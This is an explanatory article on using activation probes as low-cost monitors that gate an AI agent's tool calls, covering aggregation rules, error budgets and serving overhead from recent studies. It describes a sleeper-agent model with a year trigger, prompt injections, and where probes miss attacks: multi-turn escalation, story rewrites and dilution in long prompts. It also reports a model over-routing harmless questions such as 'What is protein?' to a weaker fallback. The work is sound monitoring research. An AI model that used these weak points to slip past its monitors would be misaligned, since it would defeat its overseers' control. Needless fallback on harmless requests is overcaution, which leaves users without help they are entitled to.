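# Latency, cost and false-positive budgets for activation-probe gating of agent actions

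## What an activation probe is and how it can gate an agent's actions

An activation probe is a small classifier attached to a language model. It takes the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text and outputs a score for some property of that text, such as whether someone is asking for help with a cyberattack. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools. It runs commands, edits files or sends email, then uses the result to choose its next step. An agent's operator may want a gate, which is a check before each action that allows it, escalates it to a slower reviewer or stops it.

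A second language model can do this checking, but it has to reprocess the agent's transcript while the agent waits. A probe uses numbers that the agent's own model has already produced, so it needs very little extra computation. However, it may be less accurate because it is much simpler than a language model, and a gate that checks every action can raise many false alarms even if it is rarely wrong about any one action.

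### From text to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers using information from the earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It typically contains several thousand numbers, none with an obvious meaning on its own.

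Those lists should contain information about what a text is for, because the model has to use it to continue the text sensibly. The text already contains that information, and the network's layers convert it into a form that a very simple classifier can use, without adding any. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this by printing a picture of a lion next to a dump of the computer code for the same picture. Both contain the same information, but people can find the lion only in the picture.

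The simplest such classifier is a linear probe. Call the activation x. The probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

z = w · x + b

The sigmoid function then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The gate raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. For the same text and model, a score of 0.88 raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in activation space, and z measures how far an activation lies along it.

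It is risky to treat the score as a probability, even though it looks like one. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the most uncertain classifications.

To find the weights, a developer collects labelled examples, runs them through the language model, saves the activations and fits w and b by logistic regression. This doesn't change the language model. The datasets can be small. McKenzie and colleagues got a significant improvement by adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run.

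A probe learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of training examples, which may not be the property its developer intended it to detect. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites an earlier deception probe that flagged conversations about deception even when the model's answer was honest.

### From diagnosis to monitoring

Alain and Bengio designed their probes to study what goes on inside image classifiers, not to gate anything. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once without influencing the model. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images, and one late in the network misclassified 31%. The error fell almost without interruption in between.

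Safety researchers later adopted activation probes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2024 probed a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 but dangerously when the year is 2024. Their linear probe detected the hidden behaviour even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In 2025 McKenzie and colleagues tested probes as monitors for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, and compared them with language models used for the same task.

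The two main studies of probes in production came next, both in January 2026. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) screened prompts for cyber misuse, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) screened exchanges, meaning a prompt together with the model's reply. Neither study scored an agent's individual actions, so most of the evidence about probes at scale comes from a related problem.

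### Where a probe can read in the agent's loop

One turn of an agent's loop runs as follows:

1. The model reads its context, which holds the operator's instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened in the task so far.
2. It writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies the arguments, such as a delete command and a file path. Some written reasoning may come before it.
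3. The software around the model executes the call.
4. The result enters the context, and the next turn begins.

The model only produces text. The surrounding software executes the tool calls that delete files or send emails, so the natural place for a gate is immediately before execution. Many agent frameworks already have a hook for running a check there. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists such hooks in several products, including the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the agent-building toolkit LangChain. In each one, the tool call waits until the check returns a decision. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), an experiment with a simulated airline agent, a rejected call never reached the tool, so the airline's records did not change.

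Both works put fixed rules into the slot. A probe's score could go there too, if the operator has access to the model's activations. A company that hosts an open model has that access, but a developer who uses a closed model through an API generally doesn't, and depends on the model's provider to run the probe.

The gate acts just before execution, but its probe can read the model's activations earlier. Kramár and colleagues scored the prompt before the model had written anything. For an agent, this is very early, since one prompt may start hours of work and may be less harmful than what follows. A probe can also take a new reading each time a tool result arrives. Kale and Vishwanath read the activation at the last token before the agent's reply to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, email or file. In the 2026 system card for Claude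 Opus 5, Anthropic reports running "prompt injection probes" at this point in many of its products. Kale and Vishwanath count these as activation probes, but Anthropic says in the system card only that they inspect tool results.

A probe can produce a new score at every token as the model writes, which is how Cunningham and colleagues monitor replies. Some information about an action is available before the model writes the command. The probes in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) use the model's state before it acts to predict whether a tool call is needed and whether the next action carries low, medium or high risk. Sarfati's *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written* used one linear readout to predict whether a coding agent's next command would change a file that existed before the agent arrived. The readout worked on calls where the model had written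 no reasoning, and it beat a language-model judge that could read the reasoning text.

Finally, a probe can wait for the finished tool call. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) read the activation at the call's last token, though they were looking for mistakes such as a wrong argument value, not misuse. This position is useful for a gate because a delete command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the path at its end, which isn't known until the call is finished. The drawback is that the agent has to wait during any further checking.

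A probe that works well on harmful prompts may not work at these later positions. An agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its messages and tool calls, can be unsafe even if no message in it is harmful. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that the direction inside the model that marks unsafe trajectories is nearly at right angles to the direction that marks harmful content. A linear probe measures distance along one direction, so a probe trained to detect harmful content may register almost nothing when an agent does damage in polite, ordinary language.

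### What an alarm sets off

An alarm is a score above the threshold. The operator decides how to respond, and the options differ greatly in how much they harm a user who has done nothing wrong.

The mildest response is logging. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding and flags some for offline review, without blocking anything. The flag there comes from the model's own written assessment, not from a probe. A warning to the agent is slightly stronger. In the "auto mode" that Anthropic describes on its engineering blog, a probe that finds a suspicious tool result adds a note to the context telling the agent to distrust that content, and the task continues. Auto mode gates actions with a separate classifier that judges each one before it executes,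 and this classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than a probe.

Escalation sends the case to a reviewer, usually another language model and sometimes a person. This forms a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and passes some cases to a more expensive one. If the reviewer decides correctly, the only effect of a false alarm from the probe is an extra review.

Refusal blocks the action or ends the reply. Fallback hands the request to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger the switch. An operator can also pause the task until a person has looked at it, which may take a while at night.

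### Counting the errors

Suppose a gate checks 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate actions | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All actions | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the gate flags, here 99 out of 9,900, also 1%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the gate misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, the remaining 80%. The flag rate is the share of all cases that the gate flags, here 179 out of 10,000, or 1.79%.

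People often confuse the false-positive rate with the flag rate, partly because a company can count its flags but does not know which of its users meant harm. The two rates are nearly equal when harmful traffic is very rare. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for production traffic is a flag rate per query. It is a poor guide to the rate per action, and a worse one to the rate per task, since a task contains many actions and any of them can be flagged.

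Research papers tend to report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC requires no threshold and, as Yeats and colleagues point out, does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing probes. However, it is a poor guide to how a gate will behave. If a probe scores 1% of harmless cases above every harmful case and the other 99% below every harmful case, its AUROC is 0.99. Yet any threshold low enough to catch a single harmful case also flags that 1% of harmless cases.

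Real probes show a similar gap. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, but that probes could work as a first filter.

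### Three budgets and a running example

A gate delays the agent, uses computation, and stops some legitimate actions and tasks by mistake. The delay recurs at every step because each allowed action must wait for the gate before it can run. The computation includes running the probe and any reviewer that checks the actions it flags, and the reviewer usually uses far more than the probe. An operator can reduce one of these burdens by increasing another. For example, sending more alarms to a careful reviewer rescues legitimate work but adds delay and computation.

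A hypothetical company runs one million agent tasks a day, each with 20 gated actions, and 100 of the tasks are harmful. The gate therefore makes 20 million decisions a day, of which 19,998,000 concern actions in legitimate tasks. The base rate of harmful tasks is 1 in 10,000. The base rate of harmful actions depends on how many actions in each harmful task are harmful. It is 1 in 200,000 if only one is, and 1 in 10,000 if all 20 are.

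Kale and Vishwanath assume that a language-model check takes about a second. Checking every action would then keep about 231 model reviewers busy around the clock and add 20 seconds to each task. A probe could remove most of that burden, but its false-positive rate would have to be very low. If it wrongly stopped one in 100,000 legitimate actions, it would still stop about 200 a day, twice the number of harmful tasks.

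## How a probe turns a long transcript into one score

A probe gives a value for every token, but a gate needs a single score to compare with its threshold. The text may be a prompt of a few dozen tokens or an agent's transcript of several hundred thousand, and the harmful part may be one sentence. The rule for combining the values determines whether that sentence can raise an alarm, and whether one suspicious word in a harmless text can raise a false one.

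### Rules for combining the values

Let zⱼ be the probe's logit for token j in a text of n tokens. The logit is the weighted sum from the previous section, before the sigmoid.

One option is to keep only the last token's value, since the last activation can contain information about everything before it. McKenzie and colleagues tried this on high-stakes conversations, and it performed consistently poorly. The mean gives every token equal weight:

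mean = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

A probe that scores each token before averaging also shows which words raised the score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes heat maps of texts, made from these per-token scores.

The opposite extreme is the maximum, which is just the largest zⱼ. An exponential moving average with a running maximum lies between the two. It smooths the values first and then takes the highest point:

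Eⱼ = α·zⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

score = the largest of E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ

Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5. The newest token then makes up half of the average, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so the average depends mostly on the last few tokens. They trained this probe as an ordinary mean probe and switched to the weighted average only when running it.

Attention weighting lets the probe learn which tokens to count. In the Gemini study, each activation first passes through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter list of numbers yⱼ. The probe then applies two learned lists of weights. One, v, gives the token's value, and the other, q, determines how much that value counts:

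attention = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here exp(a) means e to the power a, and both sums run over all the tokens. Each pair of q and v is called a "head", and a probe with several heads adds up their results. McKenzie and colleagues tested a simpler version, the softmax probe, which uses each token's own value to set its weight.

An attention probe can update its score as each token arrives, without reprocessing earlier tokens. If A is a head's current weighted average, the new average is A + β(v·y − A), where v·y is the new token's value and β is its share of all the weight so far. The program only needs to store the average and the total weight for each head.

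MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the weights and takes each head's highest value anywhere in the text:

MultiMax = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Their selected probe, the one they chose for further experiments, combines attention with a moving window. For one head and a window of w tokens ending at position t:

R(t) = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ), with both sums over the w tokens ending at t

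score = maxₜ R(t)

This is the maximum of rolling attention-weighted means. By default the window was 10 tokens long and the probe had 10 heads.

### Dilution and spikes in a small example

Suppose a probe gives these logits to a prompt of 12 tokens:

−2, −2, 5, −2, −2, −2, −2, 2, 3, 2, −2, −2

Token 3 is an alarming word in a harmless phrase, perhaps the name of an old computer virus. Tokens 8 to 10 form a harmful request. The gate raises an alarm when the combined logit exceeds 1, which corresponds to a score of 0.73.

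The table gives the result for this prompt and two variants. One adds 88 ordinary tokens, each with a logit of −2. The other keeps the alarming word but replaces the harmful request with ordinary text.

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Moving average (α = 0.5), then maximum | Rolling mean of 3 tokens, then maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming word and harmful request, 12 tokens | −0.33 | 5 | 1.78 | 2.33 |
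| The same plus 88 ordinary tokens | −1.80 | 5 | 1.78 | 2.33 |
| Alarming word only, 12 tokens | −1.42 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.33 |

Because of dilution, the mean misses the request in both harmful texts. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the long harmful text scores below the short harmless one. The maximum has the opposite problem. It is 5 every time because of the alarming word, so it doesn't separate the harmless text from the others. The moving average is only slightly better, since a single high token can raise it almost as much as three moderately high ones.

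Only the rolling mean separates the harmless text from the two harmful ones, because its window happens to be as long as the request. With a window of 10 tokens, the highest rolling mean in the first text would be 0, and the gate would miss that text.

### Training a probe to score text as it appears

A gate that monitors a model's output must also score an exchange before it is complete, although its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this mismatch by changing how they trained the probe.

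Two exchanges can open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one goes on to give weapons instructions. If a developer trains the probe to predict the final label at every token, the shared paragraph appears once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless". The probe can then do no better than score the paragraph 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

The first change was to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens. Call this average z̄ₜ. One stray token then has little effect, and the score rises only if the logits stay high for a while. The second change was to weight each position's contribution to the training loss:

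L = Σₜ wₜ·ℓₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here ℓₜ is the ordinary loss at position t, which is large when the probe confidently predicts the wrong label. The constant τ controls how strongly the weighting favours the highest logits, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

In a harmful exchange, z̄ might be −4 at one position in the opening and 3 at one position in the instructions. Because the exchange as a whole is harmful, the low score in the opening counts as an error, with an ordinary loss of about 4. But the opening position has only about a thousandth of the other position's weight, because exp(−4) is that much smaller than exp(3). It therefore adds only about 0.004 to the total, so training hardly pushes the probe to raise its score for harmless openings.

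In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes false alarms. If z̄ reaches 3 at any position, that position gets most of the weight and has a loss of about 3. This suits a streaming gate, where one alarm cuts off the rest of a reply.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Either change alone reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best. The probe also did best when it read the activations of every layer at once, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding.

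They also tried training on the highest probability reached so far, which resembles how a streaming gate is used. This worked less well, perhaps because the probe then learns only from the highest-scoring position in each training example. In deployment they replaced the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

These results are for exchanges, not agent actions. Cunningham and colleagues also cut the conversations to 20,000 tokens for this test, so the results provide little evidence about transcripts many times longer.

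### Requiring more evidence than one suspicious word

Averaging over 16 tokens doesn't remove spikes entirely. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless prompt from a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases and had thought of "Neo-Ebola". A probe trained by the method of Cunningham and colleagues flagged the prompt.

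To study such cases, He and colleagues generated 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, around 64 terms associated with biological weapons. Every probe they tried did worse on these prompts than on their main biology tests. A language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse, so simple probes aren't the only classifiers that react to keywords.

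Their remedy applies during training. They still compute the 16-token averages, but score the exchange by the mean of its eight highest windows. They also penalize uneven window scores in harmless exchanges to discourage isolated peaks.

On biology exchanges with the open model Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC restricted to false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% rose from 65% with the earlier training method to 79% with the eight-window rule, and to 82% with the penalty as well. That range is the closest to what a gate could tolerate. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight high windows may cover only 23 tokens. The rule therefore requires a sustained passage rather than evidence from separate parts of the text. Requiring 16 windows instead of eight made the results worse.

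Some harmless exchanges still caused false alarms, such as a player asking for strategy advice in *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Long conversations between experts also caused them, because technical vocabulary can keep the logits high throughout. This matters for agents because one doing legitimate security work may produce such vocabulary for hours.

The best rule also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, softmax and the mean, while the maximum and the maximum of rolling means generally did worse. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, so a rule that uses only the most suspicious passage discards useful information. The conversations were also short, averaging roughly 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons exchanges.

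Even within one subject, a probe's score can depend on the harmless examples in the test. When He and colleagues tested a version of Kramár and colleagues' rolling attention probe on Llama 3.1 8B, its restricted AUROC was 93% on red-team attacks mixed with everyday chat. It was 20% when the harmless conversations were also about biology.

### How the Gemini study tested its probes

Kramár and colleagues compared the largest set of rules on the longest texts. Their probes used activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyber misuse in prompts. The training set contained 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were multi-turn attacks and none were long prompts.

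The test covered nine kinds of prompt:

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding requests from real users |
| Short hard negatives | Legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a past breach happened |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic conversations about security that never become malicious |
| Ordinary long prompts | Coding requests padded with code repositories, averaging over 900,000 tokens |
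| Short attacks | Harmful requests that security experts wrote or selected |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests before, after or among code repositories |
| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations that start innocently and become malicious |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by published tricks for getting around safeguards |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories |

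There were 33,132 ordinary short prompts but only 812 ordinary long ones. Most of the long attacks contained requests that had appeared in short form in the probes' training data, so Kramár and colleagues removed 1,711 of the 2,147 and used the remaining 436 for evaluation. For the rewritten attacks, they used a language model to check that Gemini's answer was still harmful, because turning a request into a story might have made it harmless.

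The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting values (seeds) and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. Choosing the best seed over a middling one usually reduced test error only slightly, by a median of 0.3 percentage points. The choice of design mattered more. With middling seeds, the error was 6.4% for the mean linear probe and 2.5% for the best design.

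This "test error" is a weighted average of the nine error rates, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues also used a weighted error to set each probe's threshold, but only on short prompts, so the results for long prompts show how well both the probe and its threshold carry over from short prompts to long ones.

### What happened on very long prompts

All the rates below are per prompt. "Rolling attention" is the maximum of rolling attention-weighted means, and "scored with MultiMax" means the researchers switched to the MultiMax rule after training. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its measured performance.

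| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.5% | 1.85% | 1.73% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.72% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
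| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads | 0.5% | 1.0% | 5.19% | 2.74% |
| AlphaEvolve, early version | 0.2% | 1.11% | 7.79% | 2.87% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.41% | 3.71% |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads, scored with MultiMax | 0.4% | 6.53% | 0.0% | 4.50% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
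| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average with maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 38.14% |

The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, as expected, since it averages a short request with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The ordinary attention probe missed 87.88%. Its learned weights help, but they must add up to 1. Suppose a 20-token request has q·y values 5 higher than the surrounding text, so that each of its tokens gets about 148 times the weight of a token outside it. The request then gets 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

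In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the ordinary attention probe missed attacks but flagged 0.0% of harmless long prompts. This contradicts their statement that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts.

MultiMax instead raised too many false alarms. The 20-head version missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts. A maximum never falls as a text gets longer, and each extra token is another chance for it to rise. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt would do so 59% of the time.

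The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well but took far more resources to train. Kramár and colleagues also found that ordinary attention was among the best designs on 12 public classification tasks where the training and test texts came from the same source. The window therefore seems useful mainly when a probe has to read texts much longer than those it learned from.

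AlphaEvolve found a design similar to MultiMax without being shown it. Its early design was MultiMax with learned weights for the heads, and its final design used both the highest and the lowest values in the text. The final design and the selected probe both clearly beat the older linear and attention designs, but a statistical comparison that accounted for luck in seed selection found no clear difference between the two.

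In Kramár and colleagues' results, the rolling attention probe scored with MultiMax has a test error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beats only Flash Lite, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. Under an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks less, two other versions of the rolling attention probe did beat all three language models. The uncertainty is wide, and these figures show at most that good probes come close to the larger models on this test.

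### Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks

The selected probe's results were much worse when an attack developed over several turns or arrived as a story. These are the remaining results for ten of the sixteen classifiers:

| Classifier | Short hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
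|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.09% | 19.67% | 8.58% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.71% | 13.11% | 16.01% | 20.85% | 10.64% | 33.87% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 7.04% | 4.92% | 9.40% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 12.75% | 11.48% | 8.12% | 22.01% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| AlphaEvolve | 5.37% | 6.56% | 9.74% | 32.05% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
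| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 6.71% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Attention | 10.07% | 3.28% | 9.98% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Linear, mean | 11.41% | 8.20% | 13.69% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear, moving average with maximum | 16.78% | 75.41% | 11.37% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention, scored with MultiMax | 17.45% | 70.49% | 8.35% | 2.70% | 0.8% | 3.94% |

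The selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, about three times its miss rate on short ones. It missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks and 42.46% of rewritten attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the probe on multi-turn and rewritten attacks but worse on known jailbreaks.

The two probes at the bottom of the table missed the fewest multi-turn attacks, but they also flagged more than 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security because they had mostly learned to flag the subject. The rates for these harmless conversations are rough because the sample appears to be small. Every rate in that column is a multiple of 1/61, so the selected probe's 11.48% probably means it flagged 7 of 61 conversations.

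Multi-turn attacks are hard to detect partly because the harm may not be in any one passage. The activations in a 10-token window can still reflect earlier turns, since each one depends on the text before it, but the probe has to learn what a gradual attack looks like. The training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so the probe had few examples to learn from. An agent's task can develop in the same way, from reading files to copying them and then sending them somewhere.

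Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on the model's inputs, not on its replies, and didn't check whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a reply.

When a probe gates actions rather than a single prompt, its designer also has to choose where the maximum starts. If the maximum covers the whole transcript, a stray spike above the threshold at step 3 keeps the score above it at every later step. Restarting the maximum with each action limits the spike's effect to one action, but earlier warning signs then count only to the extent that later activations still reflect them.

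## What the gate adds in computation, memory and waiting time

Computing the probe's output is only a small part of a gate's overhead. The serving software also has to access the activations, the agent may have to wait for a decision, and the operator has to maintain the probe whenever the model changes.

### Counting operations

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each number in an activation. If a model has L layers and each activation contains d numbers (the model's width), a probe on every layer needs about 2 × L × d operations per token. A separate classifier that is itself a language model with N parameters needs about 2 × N operations per token, because it uses each parameter roughly once, also with one multiplication and one addition.

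Cunningham and colleagues used these formulas to compare a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with about 27 billion parameters, with a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B:

probe: 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

classifier: 2 × 4 billion ≈ 8 billion operations per token

Their layer count and width for the larger model are wrong. Its configuration file on Hugging Face lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which gives about 667,000 operations. The older Gemma 2 27B does have 46 layers, but its configuration file, also on Hugging Face, lists a width of 4,608. The classifier figure is about right, since the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.9 billion parameters for the language part of the 4B model, which gives 7.8 billion operations per token. With these corrections, the classifier needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe instead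 of 21,000, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The gap can be larger for an agent because its transcript keeps growing. Suppose each of 20 actions adds 1,000 tokens. The probe scores each of the 20,000 tokens once, using about 13 billion operations. A 4B classifier that saves its intermediate results between checks also processes 20,000 tokens, but uses about 155 trillion operations. If it instead reprocesses the whole transcript at every action, it processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000 and so on, for a total of 210,000 tokens and about 1,600 trillion operations. Both classifier figures are underestimates, because the formula 2 × N leaves out the work that grows with context length.

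More elaborate probes still need little computation. Kramár and colleagues put the computation for theirs at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system made of separate classifiers increased computation by 23%.

### Getting hold of the activations

Serving software normally discards a layer's activations soon after the next layer has used them, so a probe needs extra code that reads or copies them in time. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed the copying on the software used for an agent experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, in which the monitor read the activations after a tool result arrived and before the agent's next action.

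Copying one layer's activations added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight together. A pass through the model for one request took about 26 milliseconds, so even if a pass for eight took ten times as long, the copying would add less than 0.2 milliseconds. The copied activations occupied 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. Gao timed only the copying, so the probe's calculation would add to the delay.

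The memory needed to store activations grows with the number of tokens and the number of layers. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and a width of 3,584. At two bytes per number, one layer's activation for one token takes 7 KiB. Storing one layer's activations for a million-token transcript would take about 7 GB, and storing all 42 layers' would take about 300 GB.

A linear probe can avoid this storage. Its total is the sum of one part from each layer, so the software can calculate each part as that layer runs, add it to the running total and discard the activation. Spanioli and David (2026) call this layer streaming in *GATEWATCH* and compare it with buffering, which stores the activations until the pass ends.

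### What 1,000 probes cost in GateWatch

Spanioli and David designed GateWatch to run many probes at once and make their decisions readable. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often describe what a feature responds to. GateWatch selects a few features, records whether each is active, and combines the results in a short logical rule using AND, OR, NOT and XOR.

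Spanioli and David ran 1,000 probes of each kind alongside Gemma-2-9B on one A100 graphics processor, using the serving program vLLM. They measured throughput (how much text the system produces per second) and the memory left for the key–value cache. This cache holds intermediate results for tokens the model has already read, so its size limits how many requests the system can handle at once. The table gives each measure as a share of its value without probes. The last column shows how much the 99th-percentile time per output token rose under a load of eight requests a second.

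| Kind of probe | Weights | Cache capacity | Throughput | Rise in slow-token time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 20, last token** | | | | |
| Linear, streamed | 6.8 MiB | 99.9% | 98.1% | 0.6% |
| Small neural network | 110 MiB | 99.7% | 96.8% | 2.3% |
| GateWatch | 26 MiB | 99.9% | 97.6% | 1.0% |
| **All 42 layers, last token** | | | | |
| Linear, buffered | 287 MiB | 94.8% | 92.3% | 4.5% |
| Linear, streamed | 287 MiB | 99.4% | 95.2% | 10.3% |
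| Small neural network | 4,594 MiB | 86.8% | 84.9% | 16.8% |
| GateWatch | 30 MiB | 99.8% | 97.5% | 4.4% |
| **All 42 layers, all tokens** | | | | |
| Linear, buffered | 287 MiB | 76.5% | 85.1% | not measured |
| Linear, streamed | 287 MiB | 99.3% | 95.8% | 8.4% |
| Small neural network | 4,594 MiB | 68.5% | 81.3% | 23.7% |
| GateWatch | 27 MiB | 99.8% | 97.1% | 5.5% |

Throughput fell by more than operation counts alone would predict. A thousand linear probes on one layer need about 7 million operations per token, roughly 0.04% of what Gemma-2-9B needs, yet they reduced throughput by 1.9%. Buffering activations from all 42 layers reduced it by 7.2% before any probe had used them, so an operator with a single all-layer probe would see that reduction too.

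Streaming recovers most of the loss. When a linear probe averages over all tokens, the buffered version uses 588 KiB per request to keep a running average of every number in every layer. The streamed version keeps only one running total per probe, which takes 3.9 KiB for all 1,000 probes. However, for probes on all layers at the last token, streaming raised throughput but more than doubled the rise in slow-token time.

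GateWatch's savings come with some loss of accuracy. On 24 text-classification tasks, such as detecting spam and clickbait, its rules averaged 80.5% accuracy when limited to five logical operations. A plain linear probe averaged 83.8%, even though it read only the last token at layer 20 and GateWatch could use every layer and token. When GateWatch was restricted to that same token and layer, its accuracy fell to 74.0%.

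It did worst on tasks that require comparing sentences or reasoning about how ideas relate, where it trailed a probe using the full set of autoencoder features by 5.6 percentage points. This could be a problem for a gate, because whether a delete command is harmful often depends on what the user asked for.

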